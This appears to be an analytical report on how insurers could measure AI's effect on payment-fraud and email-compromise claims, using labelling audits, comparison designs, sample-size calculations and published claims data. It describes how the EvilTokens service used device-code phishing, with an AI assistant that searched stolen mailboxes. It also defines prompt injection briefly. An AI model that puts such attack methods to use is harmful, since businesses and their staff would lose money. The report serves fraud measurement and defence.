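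$$\text{AI-attributable share} = \text{share of losses with AI} \times \frac{RR - 1}{RR}$$

If 60% of losses involve AI and RR is 1.25, the attributable share is 60% × 20% = 12%.

Uncertainty about labels and uncertainty about RR compound each other. Every row of the table starts from an observed share of 15.5% and uses a specificity of 99%.

| Sensitivity | True share with AI | Attributable share if RR = 1 | If RR = 1.25 | If RR = 2 |
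|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 0% | 15% | 38% |
| 30% | 50% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| 60% | 25% | 0% | 5% | 12% |

If an insurer labels 15.5% of its fraud claims as AI cases, the share of thefts that would not have happened without AI could be anywhere from zero to more than a third.

RR is the success rate of fraud attempts that use AI divided by the success rate of those that don't. It can't be estimated from claim files alone, because companies claim only for attempts that succeeded. If half of an insurer's fraud claims involve AI, criminals may have used AI in half of all attempts with no effect on success, or in a fifth of attempts with four times the success rate of the rest. Email providers such as Microsoft see many of the failed attempts, but they may never learn who paid. Estimating RR would require both kinds of record, and evidence that the criminals who use AI are no more skilled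 than the others.

The formula also leaves out extra attempts that AI makes possible. If AI doubled the number of attempts but changed nothing else, RR would be 1 and the formula would give an attributable share of zero. Capturing that increase would require the earlier ratio $R$, which includes the number of attempts. No label on a claim can show whether the attempt would have happened without AI.

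### A better way to record AI

Insurers could still record AI use much better than they do. The claim form should offer levels of confidence, each with a fixed standard of evidence, because a yes-or-no box would force handlers to guess. One possible scheme follows.

| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | Specialists identify a clone in a recording, or police find the AI tools that the criminal used |
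| Probable | The employee spoke live with someone whose voice or face they knew, and that person was not on the call |
| Possible | There are indirect signs, such as the code comments in the August 2026 emails |
| No sign found | The handler examined the original messages or recordings |
| Not examined | The evidence is missing, or nobody looked |

The last two levels need to be separate. Otherwise, an insurer whose handlers stop looking for AI will seem to have less AI fraud. Handlers should also fill in the form for every social engineering claim, including those in which nobody suspects AI, because most of the errors are likely to be in those claims.

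A second field should record what persuaded the employee to pay. A call in the chief executive's cloned voice probably mattered if the employee had ignored two emails and paid only after the call, but probably didn't if the employee had already prepared the payment. Employees' answers are weak evidence, since people may not know why they believed something, but they at least concern whether AI had an effect, not just whether it was used.

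To measure sensitivity, the insurer can ask experts to audit a random sample. In the example with 1,000 claims and 155 labels, the experts might check all 155 labelled claims and 100 of the other 845. If they confirm 150 of the labels and find AI in 41 of the 100, the estimated total is about 496 claims, close to the true 500. With a sample of 100, chance alone could move this estimate by about 80 claims in either direction.

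Experts will often be unable to tell whether AI was involved, especially with emails. Suppose that of the 100 unlabelled claims, they find AI in 25, rule it out in 45 and can't tell in 30. The true share across all claims is then between about 36%, if none of the undecided cases involved AI, and about 61%, if all of them did. Publishing this range would be more honest than publishing either number alone, and a narrower range in later years would show that detection had improved.

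The experts also need testing. An insurer could measure their false alarm rate by mixing emails from 2021 fraud claims, with the dates removed, into the new ones, as with the claim photographs discussed earlier. It could also add emails it had generated with current AI models to see how many the experts missed. To compare two years, the same experts should assess claims from both years in one batch, so that a change in their skill isn't mistaken for a change in how often criminals use AI.

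Deciding whether AI was involved depends on insurers keeping the evidence. A screenshot of an email lacks the hidden code where Microsoft found most of its clues, so the insurer needs the original file. It should also keep voicemails and recordings of video meetings where the law allows. Many phone calls aren't recorded, so the employee's account is the only evidence of what was said. Keeping files also lets experts re-examine old claims when detection methods improve.

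Insurers should also record the sender's web domain and the receiving bank account. The criminals behind the August campaign registered domains that imitated real companies. Suppose ten companies with different insurers had each paid a $50,000 invoice. Each insurer would have seen one ordinary invoice fraud. By matching the domains against Microsoft's findings, the insurers could have linked all ten thefts to a campaign with signs of AI, without judging the wording of any email.

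Policy wording affects how carefully insurers and policyholders check whether AI was involved. In Hinton's account of the RAND report, some insurers explicitly cover AI losses and some exclude them, but the largest group does neither. Under that group's policies, the use of AI often won't affect the payment, so neither side has much reason to investigate it. When an insurer adds cover for deepfakes, policyholders have a reason to keep recordings and to mention a suspicious voice. An exclusion gives policyholders a reason not to mention AI and gives the insurer a reason to look for it.

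A change in policy wording can therefore change sensitivity in the same year. If an insurer added deepfake cover and sensitivity rose from 30% to 60%, it would see the same apparent doubling as in the earlier example. To limit this, insurers could ask the AI questions only for statistics, after settling the claim, and tell policyholders that the answers can't change the payment. They could also compare only claims under policies whose wording stayed the same.

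## Estimating the effect of AI by comparison, and how many claims that takes

Insurers can look for an effect of AI without labelling a single claim. They would take one group of claims that AI should have increased and another that AI should have left alone, and check whether the two changed differently. With $T$ for the claim frequency in the affected group and $C$ for the frequency in the comparison group, the estimated effect is

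$$\text{effect} = \frac{T_{\text{after}}/T_{\text{before}}}{C_{\text{after}}/C_{\text{before}}}$$

If payment fraud claims rise 30% while comparison claims rise 10%, the estimated effect of AI is a factor of 1.30/1.10, or about 1.18. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that payment fraud claims would also have risen 10% if criminals had not had AI. Data cannot confirm this assumption, but some comparisons make it more believable than others.

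### Five comparisons

| Comparison | What has to be true | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after a date, such as the release of ChatGPT | Fraud would have continued on its earlier trend | Policy terms, defences or criminals' other methods changed too |
| Fraud types that AI should help, against types it shouldn't | Both would have changed by the same percentage | Criminals switch between types, or use AI for both |
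| Countries where AI removed a language barrier, against English-speaking ones | Fraud would have followed the same trend in both | Local rules or insurance markets change |
| Companies without callback checks, against those with them | The ratio between their claim rates would have stayed the same | AI raises fraud by the same percentage in both |
| Before and after a criminal service arrives or disappears | Nothing else changed at that time | Criminals move to or from other services |

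A before-and-after comparison has no second group, so the earlier trend serves as the comparison. If claims were already rising 8% a year and then rise 15%, the estimated effect is 1.15/1.08, an increase of about 6%. AI also lacks a clear starting date. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but convincing live deepfakes came later, and criminals took up each tool gradually. Repeating the calculation with a false date, such as November 2020, is a useful check. If it produces an "effect" of similar size, the method is measuring something other than AI.

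Theft by employees is a reasonable comparison for payment fraud, since someone who already has access to the accounts needs little help from AI. Ransomware is a worse comparison, even though cyber insurers have many such claims, because ransomware gangs can use AI too. If AI raised ransomware and payment fraud by 20% each, the comparison would show no effect. It would overstate the effect if criminals switched from ransomware to payment fraud. Suppose an insurer gets 100 claims of each type before the switch, then 90 for ransomware and 110 for payment fraud after it. The estimate is 110/90, or 1.22, though the total number of claims hasn't changed.

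An insurer could also compare claims from countries with different languages. The scam workers who used ChatGPT to write in Italian gained more from it than those who already wrote good English, so claims from Italian companies should have risen faster than claims from American ones. The comparison would measure only the extra effect in Italy and leave out whatever AI added to fraud in English. Translation software had weakened the language barrier before ChatGPT, and an insurer may have few Italian customers.

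Comparing countries has worked for another kind of cybercrime, the DDoS attack, in which a criminal floods a website or internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Some websites sell these attacks for a few dollars. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) describes how Britain's National Crime Agency bought search adverts from December 2017 to June 2018 to warn potential buyers that the attacks are illegal. Attacks on British targets stayed flat for six months while attacks on other countries kept rising. Without the other countries for comparison, the adverts would have seemed to have no effect.

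Comparing companies that use callback checks with companies that don't can show whether the checks work better or worse against AI fraud than against ordinary fraud, but not how much fraud AI adds. In a callback check, staff phone a known number before they pay, which should stop a fake request however convincing it is. Suppose companies without checks suffer 10 frauds per 1,000 policies and companies with checks suffer 4. If AI makes every deception 25% more likely to work, the rates rise to 12.5 and 5. Both have risen by 25%, so comparing the percentage increases gives an estimated effect of zero. The gap between the rates widens from 6 to 7.5, but a 25% increase in attempts for any other reason would widen it by the same amount.

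Insurers' records of checks are also unreliable. A company may state on its application that it makes verification calls even though its staff skip them, and some checks fail because the criminals answer them, as in the Teams case.

### EvilTokens, from launch to takedown

A criminal service has a launch date and sometimes a closing date. EvilTokens, which sold tools for breaking into email accounts, appeared in February 2026. In *Microsoft and partners disrupt EvilTokens, a comprehensive cybercrime service for financial fraud*, Kapko (2026) reports that about 1,000 criminals used it, paying $1,500 up front and $500 a month. Microsoft linked it to more than 12,000 compromised inboxes at over 10,000 organisations. On 15 September, under a court order, Microsoft and its partners seized 50 of the service's websites and disabled more than 175 supporting domains. Three days later, police in London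 arrested two men.

IntelFusions' *Microsoft disrupts AI phishing kit that hit 12,000 inboxes* (2026) explains how an attack worked. An employee received an email with a deadline, such as a password about to expire, and followed a link to a page that displayed a code. The page then opened Microsoft's genuine sign-in page for devices without a proper keyboard, such as smart TVs. When the employee entered the code there, it signed the criminal in. The criminal didn't need a password, and multifactor authentication (asking for a second proof of identity) didn't stop the attack because the employee had approved the sign-in. An AI assistant then read the employee's mailbox and identified who in the company could move money.

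If EvilTokens added to insured losses, claims for business email compromise should have risen after February and fallen after 15 September. Some of the effect would appear in funds transfer fraud claims, since Coalition found that 52% of those in 2025 began with a compromised email account. An insurer should therefore count both types together.

According to *Microsoft and Coinbase probe leads to arrest of crooks behind ‘EvilTokens’* (Roberts, 2026), EvilTokens attacked Microsoft Outlook accounts. Policyholders with another email provider can therefore serve as a comparison group, since the service should not have been able to reach them. The same is true of Microsoft customers who had switched off device-code sign-in. Customers who switched it off are probably more careful in other ways too, but a constant difference in carefulness cancels out of the formula.

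Unfortunately, other events at about the same times could also have changed the number of claims. According to Microsoft's *How a global coalition disrupted Tycoon* (2026), in January the company disrupted RedVDS, which rented cheap virtual computers to criminals. In March it disrupted Tycoon2FA, a phishing service that captured passwords and login sessions. Claims could have stayed flat that spring because EvilTokens added some while the disruption of Tycoon2FA prevented others. Coalition's business email compromise claims had also begun to rise in late 2025, as Woods notes, before EvilTokens existed.

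The closing date is no better for a comparison. Microsoft's quarterly report, *Email threat landscape*, counts 41% more phishing emails in September 2026 than in August. *Microsoft helped shut down an “App Store” for criminals* (Cawley, 2026) reports that the company helped close another criminal service in October, one linked to more than a billion malicious messages. Criminals could also keep using what they had already copied from victims' mailboxes, so some frauds that began with EvilTokens would have happened after it closed.

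It isn't even clear what counts as part of EvilTokens. Cisco Talos' *ARToken inside an EvilTokens affiliate panel targeting Microsoft 365* describes another control panel for criminals that shares infrastructure with EvilTokens. Criminals also kept using the device-code trick after the takedown. ThreatRoundup's *Device-Code Phishers Plant 468 Rogue Devices in 305 Entra Tenants* (2026) reports findings by the security company Huntress that a single operation used the trick in November to register 468 fake devices to accounts at 305 organisations. Huntress has not tied that operation to any named group.

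### Separating the AI from the rest of the service

Even if claims rose and fell exactly when expected, the change would reflect the combined effect of everything EvilTokens sold. Besides the AI assistant, subscribers got 44 ready-made email themes, video tutorials, customer support and web hosting on services that security teams trust. The device-code trick doesn't require AI. Microsoft attributes the high success rate of a related campaign to automation and to generating codes on demand, which avoided the problem of codes expiring after the usual 15 minutes.

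Suppose an insurer would have received 100 claims without EvilTokens, 120 with a version that had no AI, and 130 with the real one. The whole service would have raised claims by 30%, but its AI would have raised them by about 8% (130/120). Comparing claims before and after the takedown can at best measure the 30%, because nobody ever sold the version without AI.

Insurers might have been able to separate the two if an AI company had cut off the service's access to its models several months before the seizures. The claims from those months would then have come from EvilTokens without part of its AI. Server logs might also show which mailboxes criminals ran through the assistant, and insurers could check whether those break-ins led to claims more often. But criminals would probably have used the assistant on the most promising mailboxes, so this comparison would exaggerate the effect of the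 AI.

Labeling complaints directly can't replace a comparison, because so few victims can be linked to EvilTokens. Microsoft linked only 13 FBI complaints to it, with losses of about $1.7 million, and considers this a conservative estimate. At the 2025 rate, the FBI would receive about 14,400 complaints of business email compromise in seven months. If the true number from EvilTokens were 50 times what Microsoft found, it would still add less than 5% to that total.

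### How long takedowns last

The best evidence on takedowns comes from the market for DDoS attacks. In December 2022 the FBI seized 49 web domains, which took down half of the services then selling attacks. Vu and colleagues measured the effects using millions of attack records and the traffic to the seized sites. Over half of the sites returned at new addresses, typically within a day, but drew 80–90% fewer visitors. The number of attacks worldwide fell by 20–40%. Police seized another 13 domains in May 2023, with minimal effect on attacks. Across all the data, the reductions lasted about six weeks at most. An operation in December 2018 had also reduced attacks for only a few weeks.

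EvilTokens customers paid hundreds of dollars a month and expected a profit, so they had more reason to look for a replacement than DDoS customers, who often pay a few dollars to disrupt an online game. But fewer services may have been able to replace EvilTokens.

Tycoon2FA is a closer parallel, but the evidence about it conflicts. Microsoft detected 15.1 million phishing messages a month from the service in the second half of 2025 and 1.2 million in June 2026, a fall of 92%. Much of that fall came before the takedown, because the volume had already dropped to 8.9 million in February. The fall from February to June was 87%, which is still much larger and longer-lasting than any in the DDoS market.

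In *Tycoon2FA Phishing-as-a-Service Platform Persists Following Takedown*, by contrast, the security company CrowdStrike reports that daily activity dropped to a quarter of its earlier level for two days and then recovered. Okta's *Tycoon 2FA phishing actors disperse, branch into new attacks* reports that new hosting for the service began appearing within a day or two. Each company sees only the attacks that reach its own systems, and they don't all count the same thing, so a lasting fall in emails and a quick recovery in some attacks could both have happened.

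Insurers care whether companies lose less money, whichever service the criminals use. ThreatCluster's *Post-Tycoon 2FA Takedown*, a summary of press reports, says that Tycoon2FA fell from over 9 million attacks a month to just over 2 million, while its competitor Mamba 2FA rose from nearly 8 million to over 15 million. If those figures are right, Mamba 2FA gained about as many attacks as Tycoon2FA lost. Microsoft, however, found that no single service replaced Tycoon2FA at a comparable scale. An insurer with enough claims might be able to settle the disagreement.

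### How many claims a comparison needs

Claims vary by chance from one period to the next, so a study needs enough of them to tell a real change from luck. The usual standard is at most a 5% chance of reporting a change when nothing has changed, and an 80% chance of finding a real change of the size the study was designed to detect, which statisticians call 80% power.

If claims arrive independently, a count that averages $n$ has a variance of $n$, and its logarithm has a variance of about $1/n$. Comparing two equal periods with about $n$ claims each means subtracting one logarithm from the other, and the variances add up to $2/n$. The standard error of the log ratio is therefore $\sqrt{2/n}$. The 5% rule requires a result at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To pass that threshold 80% of the time, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors away, or 2.8 in total. For a true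 ratio $r$ between the two periods,

$$\ln r = 2.8\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{2 \times 2.8^2}{(\ln r)^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{(\ln r)^2}$$

Coalition's claims rate was 1.54% in 2025, according to Risk & Insurance. At that rate, an insurer with 100,000 policyholders would have 1,540 claims a year, about 480 of them (31%) for business email compromise.

| Rise to detect | Claims needed in each period | Length of each period at 480 claims a year |
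|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,730 | 3.6 years |
| 25% | 315 | 8 months |
| 30% | 228 | 6 months |
| 100% | 33 | Less than a month |

The smallest rise an insurer of this size could reliably detect by comparing one full year with the next is about 20%, or 14% if it also counted funds transfer fraud. So it could detect the 25% rise predicted earlier from laboratory results, but would probably miss a rise of 10%.

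A comparison group makes the estimate more believable but less precise, because the estimate then relies on four counts with random error instead of two. If the groups are equally large, each needs twice as many claims, or about 630 per period to detect a 25% rise. At 480 claims a year, collecting them takes 16 months before the change and another 16 after it.

The insurer would have about 280 business email compromise claims in an ordinary seven months. Suppose 1% of the 10,000 organisations compromised in the EvilTokens case were its customers. If all 100 made a claim they would not otherwise have made, the total would rise by 36%, which is large enough to detect. If only 20 did, the total would rise by 7%, and the insurer would need more than 3,000 claims in each period to detect it.

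The takedown's effect would be harder to detect. If it lasted six weeks, as in the DDoS market, the insurer would have about 55 claims in that time. Claims would have to fall by 41% for the study to have 80% power, so a drop of 20–40%, like the one in December 2022, would be too small to detect with that power. Detecting a 20% fall in six weeks would take about six insurers of this size, even if every claim were independent.

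### Attacks that come in waves

Claims aren't independent when one criminal attacks many companies at once. Microsoft reported that on 1 June 2026 a campaign reached more than 67,000 people at over 42,000 organisations in less than three hours. The sender posed as sales executives to get lists of unpaid invoices, and as chief executives to redirect salaries. A script produced and sent the messages, but that doesn't mean the campaign used generative AI. If 1,000 of an insurer's customers were among the targets and 2% lost money, the insurer would receive 20 claims from that one campaign.

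A few large campaigns can account for much of a month's attacks. Microsoft counted nearly 9 million business email compromise attacks in April 2026, more than twice as many as in March, and 3.4 million in May. It attributes the jump to a few large campaigns. According to Paubox's *EvilTokens device code phishing attacks surge 1,380%*, two waves accounted for over half of the device-code incidents behind the headline figure. An insurer that compared March with April could mistake a few campaigns for a broad increase in fraud.

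Suppose that in an average year 440 claims arrive singly and one campaign produces 40 more, but some years have no campaign and others have two or three. The variance of the yearly total is then 440 + 40² = 2,040, which is 4.25 times the 480 it would be if all the claims were independent. The number of claims needed grows by the same factor, so detecting a 25% rise takes about 1,340 claims in each period, or nearly three years of data instead of eight months.

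Adding more insurers reduces random error less than it would if claims were independent, because the same campaign can hit customers of all of them. In this example, the random error in one insurer's yearly count is 9.4%. Pooling three such insurers, each with 40 claims from the same campaign, reduces it only to 8.7%. If claims were independent, pooling would reduce it from 4.6% to 2.6%. Adding more years helps more, because they include more campaigns.

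Insurers could instead use the web domains and bank accounts involved to link the claims from each campaign, and count the campaign once. This removes most of the extra noise. However, if AI mainly lets criminals run larger campaigns, counting each campaign once also removes the effect insurers are looking for. A study should report both the number of claims and the number of campaigns.

### Why cost is a weaker signal

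The average cost of a claim varies much more than the number of claims, because a few thefts are enormous. The coefficient of variation, or CV, is the standard deviation of individual losses divided by their average. The relative error of average severity is

$$\frac{\text{CV}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Funds transfer fraud made up 27% of Coalition's claims. At that share, the example insurer would receive about 416 such claims a year. If the coefficient of variation (CV) of the losses is 5, a plausible assumption when most losses are small and a few are huge, the relative error in the average loss is $5/\sqrt{416}$, or about 25%. The relative error in the number of claims is only $1/\sqrt{416}$, or about 5%.

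Detecting a given percentage rise in severity therefore takes $\text{CV}^2$ times as many claims as detecting the same rise in frequency, which is 25 times as many here. Detecting a 25% rise in average cost would take about 7,900 claims in each period, or 19 years for this insurer. If Coalition's losses from business email compromise have the same CV, the 28% fall in their average in 2025 could easily be chance.

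The relative error of total losses is $\sqrt{(1+\text{CV}^2)/n}$, which is also about 25%, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from severity. One theft as large as Arup's, about $25 million, would raise the average of 416 losses from $141,000 to about $200,000. Policy limits would keep the insurer's payment far below $25 million, which reduces the CV but also hides any growth in the largest thefts.

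Claim frequency is therefore the better signal, but it won't change if deepfakes make transfers larger but not more frequent. An insurer can partly correct for this by counting thefts above a fixed amount, such as $250,000. If a tenth of the 416 are that large, it could detect a rise of about 84% in their number from one year to the next. That is imprecise, but average severity would have to rise more than two and a half times to be equally detectable.

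### A study protocol

A study of AI's effect on payment fraud could compare 2026 with 2022, the last year in which criminals had little access to generative AI. It would need to follow these steps.

1. Fix the hypothesis before anyone opens the claim files. It might be that claims for business email compromise and funds transfer fraud, counted together, rose at least 25% per policy relative to the comparison group. The researchers should also write down the dates, the definitions and the result that would count against them, such as a 95% confidence interval that lies entirely below 1.25.

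2. Choose the comparison group in advance and test it. Theft by employees is one candidate. If its frequency and that of payment fraud already moved differently from 2019 to 2022, it is a poor guide to what would have happened without AI. A second comparison, for example between countries, is useful because it is likely to fail for different reasons.

3. Hold the mix of policies fixed by type, company size and country, and count only losses above the retentions of both years. The researchers should then repeat the analysis for companies that the same insurer covered throughout.

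4. Let the data mature. Each year's claims should have the same time to arrive, such as 12 months after the year ends. The final result for 2026 would then have to wait until the end of 2027.

5. Pool several insurers under one set of definitions. Pooling matters most for the comparison group, because a single insurer may have few employee theft claims. Someone outside the companies should match thefts that led to two claims, link those that came from one campaign, and calculate the error from the number of campaigns. The insurers should agree at the start to publish the result even if it shows no effect.

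## What claims showed from 2024 to late 2026

No insurer seems to have published a study of this kind, so the evidence consists of insurers' annual reports, a broker's count of incidents and remarks to journalists. The most detailed figures come from Coalition, Chubb and Resilience, which insure different kinds of companies and define a claim differently.

### More compromised inboxes, less stolen money

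Coalition's customers are in the United States, Canada, Britain, Australia and Germany. Risk & Insurance gives a claims rate of 1.21% for companies with less than $25 million in revenue and 5.72% for those with more than $100 million. The overall rate of 1.54% is much closer to the rate for the smaller companies, so most customers are probably small.

Woods describes that overall rate as relatively stable from 2022, when ChatGPT came out, through 2025. It fell 7% in 2024, according to Coalition's *2025 Cyber Claims Report* (2025), and rose 3% in 2025, which left it about 4% below the 2023 level.

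A stable total can hide changes in particular crimes. Coalition (2026) published the percentage changes in the table below, and Risk & Insurance published the frequencies. The last two columns show the expected loss per policy, which is frequency multiplied by average loss. The 2024 values were calculated by reversing the percentage changes.

| Type of claim | Frequency, 2025 | Average loss, 2025 | Loss per policy, 2024 | Loss per policy, 2025 |
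|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business email compromise | 0.47% (+15%) | $27,000 (−28%) | $153 | $127 |
| Funds transfer fraud | 0.42% (−18%) | $141,000 (−14%) | $840 | $592 |
| Ransomware | 0.32% (flat) | $262,000 (−19%) | $1,035 | $838 |
| All claims | 1.54% (+3%) | $116,000 (−19%) | $2,141 | $1,786 |

Losses from the two kinds of email and payment fraud together fell 28%, from $993 to $719 per policy. Coalition recovered less stolen money in 2025 ($21.8 million) than in 2024 ($31 million), so better recovery doesn't explain the drop.

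Some of the apparent fall in severity probably arises because the 2024 claims had more time to develop than those from the later year. Coalition first reported an average loss of $115,000 across all 2024 claims. A 19% fall to $116,000 implies that the 2024 average had since grown to about $143,000.

| Average loss | 2024, as first published | 2024, implied a year later | 2025, as first published |
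|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | $115,000 | $143,000 | $116,000 |
| Business email compromise | $35,000 | $37,500 | $27,000 |
| Funds transfer fraud | $185,000 | $164,000 | $141,000 |

The overall average as first published didn't fall from 2024 to 2025. Coalition probably revised the 2024 figure because some costs came in late, though it may have had another reason, such as a change of method. If the average for 2025 claims grows by as much, it will also end up near $144,000.

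The fraud comparison is more reliable, since the 2025 averages are lower than both versions of the 2024 averages. The $185,000 may not be fully comparable with the others, because Insurance Journal (2025) calls it an initial loss, which suggests that it includes money later recovered. Insurance Journal also reports that the average loss from business email compromise rose 23% in 2024. The 2023 average was therefore about $28,500, so most of the 28% fall in 2025 reversed the previous year's rise.

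Criminals may also be changing whom they deceive. In 71% of the 2025 transfer frauds, criminals used social engineering, and the average loss was $127,000. In another 20%, they sent false instructions directly to the bank, and the average loss was $218,000. Coalition suggests that attackers increasingly bypass employees in this way, according to Risk & Insurance. If so, fewer employees may be making fraudulent payments because some criminals now deceive their employers' banks instead.

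### The rise in email compromise

Business email compromise, which Woods defines as an attacker gaining access to an inbox, is the clearest candidate for an effect of AI. He reports that these claims became 30% more frequent in late 2025 and kept rising in 2026, and he describes them as an emerging exception while claims were otherwise stable. The 30% figure comes from Coalition's *Risk Intelligence Briefing* (2026), which uses claims from more than 110,000 policyholders to distinguish crimes where AI has driven a spike in claims from those where it hasn't yet.

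The 30% rise is compatible with the 15% rise for 2025 as a whole. If claims had come in at the old rate until the end of June and 30% faster after that, the year's total would have been 15% higher. By the sample-size rule in the previous section, an insurer as large as Coalition could barely detect a 30% rise that lasted six months, and could not detect one that lasted three. Chance is a less likely explanation because the rise continued into 2026.

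Woods sees growing evidence that AI automation is contributing to the rise. Criminals used to write phishing messages, steal passwords and search inboxes largely by hand, and AI can increasingly do all of this for them. His example is EvilTokens, but that service appeared after the rise had begun, so it can explain at most the later part.

An older service, Tycoon2FA, fits the timing better because it was already very active in the second half of 2025. Its method of capturing login sessions doesn't require AI. Its customers may have used AI to write their emails, but a good phishing kit that spread quickly could have produced a 30% rise in compromised inboxes without it.

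Criminals can also break into more inboxes without stealing more money. A company may need investigators and lawyers after a break-in even if no money is stolen, and those costs probably make up much of the $27,000 average. In 2025, break-ins became more frequent while fraudulent transfers became rarer. Either criminals attempted fewer transfers per break-in or companies stopped more of them.

A rise in inbox break-ins could still lead to more transfer fraud later. About half of the transfer frauds in Coalition's claims start in a compromised inbox, and criminals may read the mail for weeks before they find an invoice worth intercepting. If the extra break-ins since late 2025 led to thefts, transfer fraud claims should have risen in 2026.

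### Why large companies' claims cost more

Chubb also insures much larger companies and sorts its claims by company size instead of by crime. For its American customers, small means less than $100 million in revenue, mid-size means $100 million to $999 million, and large means $1 billion or more. The last two columns again show frequency multiplied by average loss.

| US companies | Claims per 100 policies, 2024 and 2025 | Average loss, 2024 and 2025 | Loss per policy, 2024 | Loss per policy, 2025 |
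|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1.21, 1.39 | $215,000, $142,000 | $2,600 | $2,000 |
| Mid-size | 6.02, 5.22 | $619,000, $759,000 | $37,300 | $39,600 |
| Large | 15.16, 9.95 | $2.2 million, $4.4 million | $336,000 | $441,000 |

The average loss per claim doubled for large companies, which was the headline figure in Insurance Journal (2026). But their claims became a third less frequent, so their expected loss per policy rose by only 31%. Small companies' claims became more frequent, while their expected loss per policy fell.

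Chubb attributes the higher losses at mid-size and large companies partly to business interruption, meaning income lost while systems are down, and to lawsuits over data breaches and privacy. In one of its cases, law firms sent a mid-size company thousands of demands because a tracking tool on its website had passed user data to other companies, and the company settled for about $6.5 million. In Chubb's example of social engineering, a new employee changed a supplier's bank details after a fake email, and the company lost a little over $100,000, about 1/65 of that settlement. Payment fraud at these companies could double without noticeably changing an average dominated by lawsuits and outages.

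Chubb's regional figures allow a rough version of the language comparison described in the previous section. In Europe and Britain, where Chubb counts companies with up to $10 million in revenue as small, claims from small companies rose from 0.85 to 1.58 per 100 policies in 2025. In Australia and New Zealand, where criminals always needed only English, the rate for small companies barely changed, from 0.28 to 0.29. This is what we would expect if AI had removed a language barrier.

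There are good reasons to doubt it, though. The European figure includes Britain, where people speak English. Mid-size and large companies in the same region made fewer claims than the year before, although criminals writing to them face the same languages. Small European companies had also made 1.58 claims per 100 policies in 2020, two years before ChatGPT. Chubb could settle this by publishing the payment frauds separately for each country.

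### How a share can rise while losses fall

Phishing, social engineering and transfer fraud accounted for 17.7% of Resilience's incurred losses in the first half of 2024 and 85.3% in the first half of 2026. AI tools improved over the same period, but these figures alone don't show that fraud increased, because its share would also rise if other losses fell.

But a share can rise because other losses fall. Resilience publishes enough to calculate the amounts:

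$$\text{cost} = \text{claims per 100 policies} \times \text{share with a loss} \times \text{average loss} \times \text{share from social engineering}$$

In the first half of 2024, Resilience received 49.6 claims per 100 policies. Of those claims, 6.3% led to a loss, and the average loss was $846,000. Losses therefore came to $2.64 million per 100 policies, 17.7% of which is $468,000.

| Half-year | Claims per 100 policies | Share with a loss | Average loss | Social engineering share | All losses per 100 policies | Social engineering losses per 100 policies |
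|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2024 | 49.6 | 6.3% | $846,000 | 17.7% | $2.64 million | $468,000 |
| Second half of 2024 | 38.6 | 7.2% | $907,000 | 41.3% | $2.52 million | $1.04 million |
| First half of 2025 | 33.7 | 7.3% | $784,000 | 46.9% | $1.93 million | $905,000 |
| Second half of 2025 | 40.5 | 6.3% | $477,000 | 75.2% | $1.22 million | $915,000 |
| First half of 2026 | 45.9 | 3.4% | $470,000 | 85.3% | $0.73 million | $626,000 |

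The share grew nearly fivefold in two years, but the cost per 100 policies rose by only a third. Since the second half of 2024, the cost has fallen by 40% while the share has doubled.

Losses from vendors, the outside suppliers on which companies depend, changed the most. They fell from 81.5% of incurred losses in the first half of 2024, or about $2.15 million per 100 policies, to 2.3% in the first half of 2026, or about $17,000 per 100 policies. Resilience contrasts the quiet first half of 2026 with the attacks on Change Healthcare, a payment processor for American hospitals and doctors, and CDK Global, which supplies software to car dealers. Each attack stopped many companies from working for weeks.

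Without the vendor losses, the two-year rise disappears. Social engineering caused 96% of the remaining losses in the first half of 2024 and 87% in the first half of 2026. In between, the share fell to 49% and then rose again, so a comparison starting in late 2024 would still show an increase. A few large claims could easily cause these swings, since only 1.6 to 3.1 claims per 100 policies led to a loss in each half-year.

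The latest figures are also preliminary. Resilience notes that most of its claims from the first half of 2026 are still undeveloped and will become more expensive. Only 3.4% had led to a loss when it published the report. If that share reaches 6.3%, as it did for the previous half-year, and nothing else changes, social engineering would cost $1.16 million per 100 policies, the highest of the five periods. It isn't yet clear from the data whether these losses are falling or rising.

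The mix of customers also changed. Claims roughly doubled in a year while claims per policy rose by 36%, so the number of policies must have grown by nearly half. If the new customers had weaker or stronger controls than the old ones, that could have changed the figures in every column of the table.

### Deception that ends in a ransom

Most of the social engineering losses in Resilience's figures aren't payment fraud. Resilience classifies each loss both by how the attack began and by the type of loss that resulted. "Social engineering" describes how the attack began, so the category can include attacks that end in extortion. In one case, an employee of an architecture firm received a flood of emails and then a Teams call from someone who claimed to be on the company's security team and offered to help. The employee installed a remote-access tool, and the criminals used it to steal and encrypt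 data, then demanded $2 million.

Extortion made up 73% of Resilience's losses in the first half of 2026, and 85% of losses started with social engineering. These shares add up to 158%, so at least 58% of all losses must have involved both. Extortion therefore accounted for at least two thirds of the losses that Resilience traces to social engineering.

Transfer fraud is the claims category that corresponds to payment fraud. Its share of losses rose from 2.9% to 9.2% over the two years, even though the losses themselves fell from about $77,000 to about $67,000 per 100 policies. The number of transfer fraud claims per policy fell by about a tenth, after a peak in the first half of 2025.

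Resilience concludes from the larger share that each transfer fraud is getting substantially more expensive, but its own numbers support this only weakly. Dividing the losses by the claims gives an average of about $32,000 in the first half of 2024 and $31,000 in the first half of 2026. The average for all of 2024 was lower, roughly $25,000, so the increase is between zero and about 25%, depending on the starting point.

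These averages look small next to Coalition's $141,000 because Resilience counts so many claims that cost it nothing. It recorded 45.9 claims per 100 policies in six months, equivalent to about 92 a year, which is sixty times Coalition's rate. Resilience's customers are much larger, but that can't explain the whole gap. Many of its claims are probably what other insurers would call notifications.

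### No losses from AI, yet more convincing fraud

Resilience says it has seen no losses attributable to AI, but also that AI has made social engineering more convincing, which it calls AI's clearest effect on its portfolio. These statements are compatible only because Resilience means something different by an AI loss in each.

The first refers mainly to what Resilience calls AI-specific attack vectors. Its examples are prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that an AI system will read), attacks on AI models themselves and the misuse of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). A criminal who clones a voice to request a bank transfer is doing none of these. Under this definition, the number of AI losses would be zero even if AI had played a part in every payment fraud in the portfolio.

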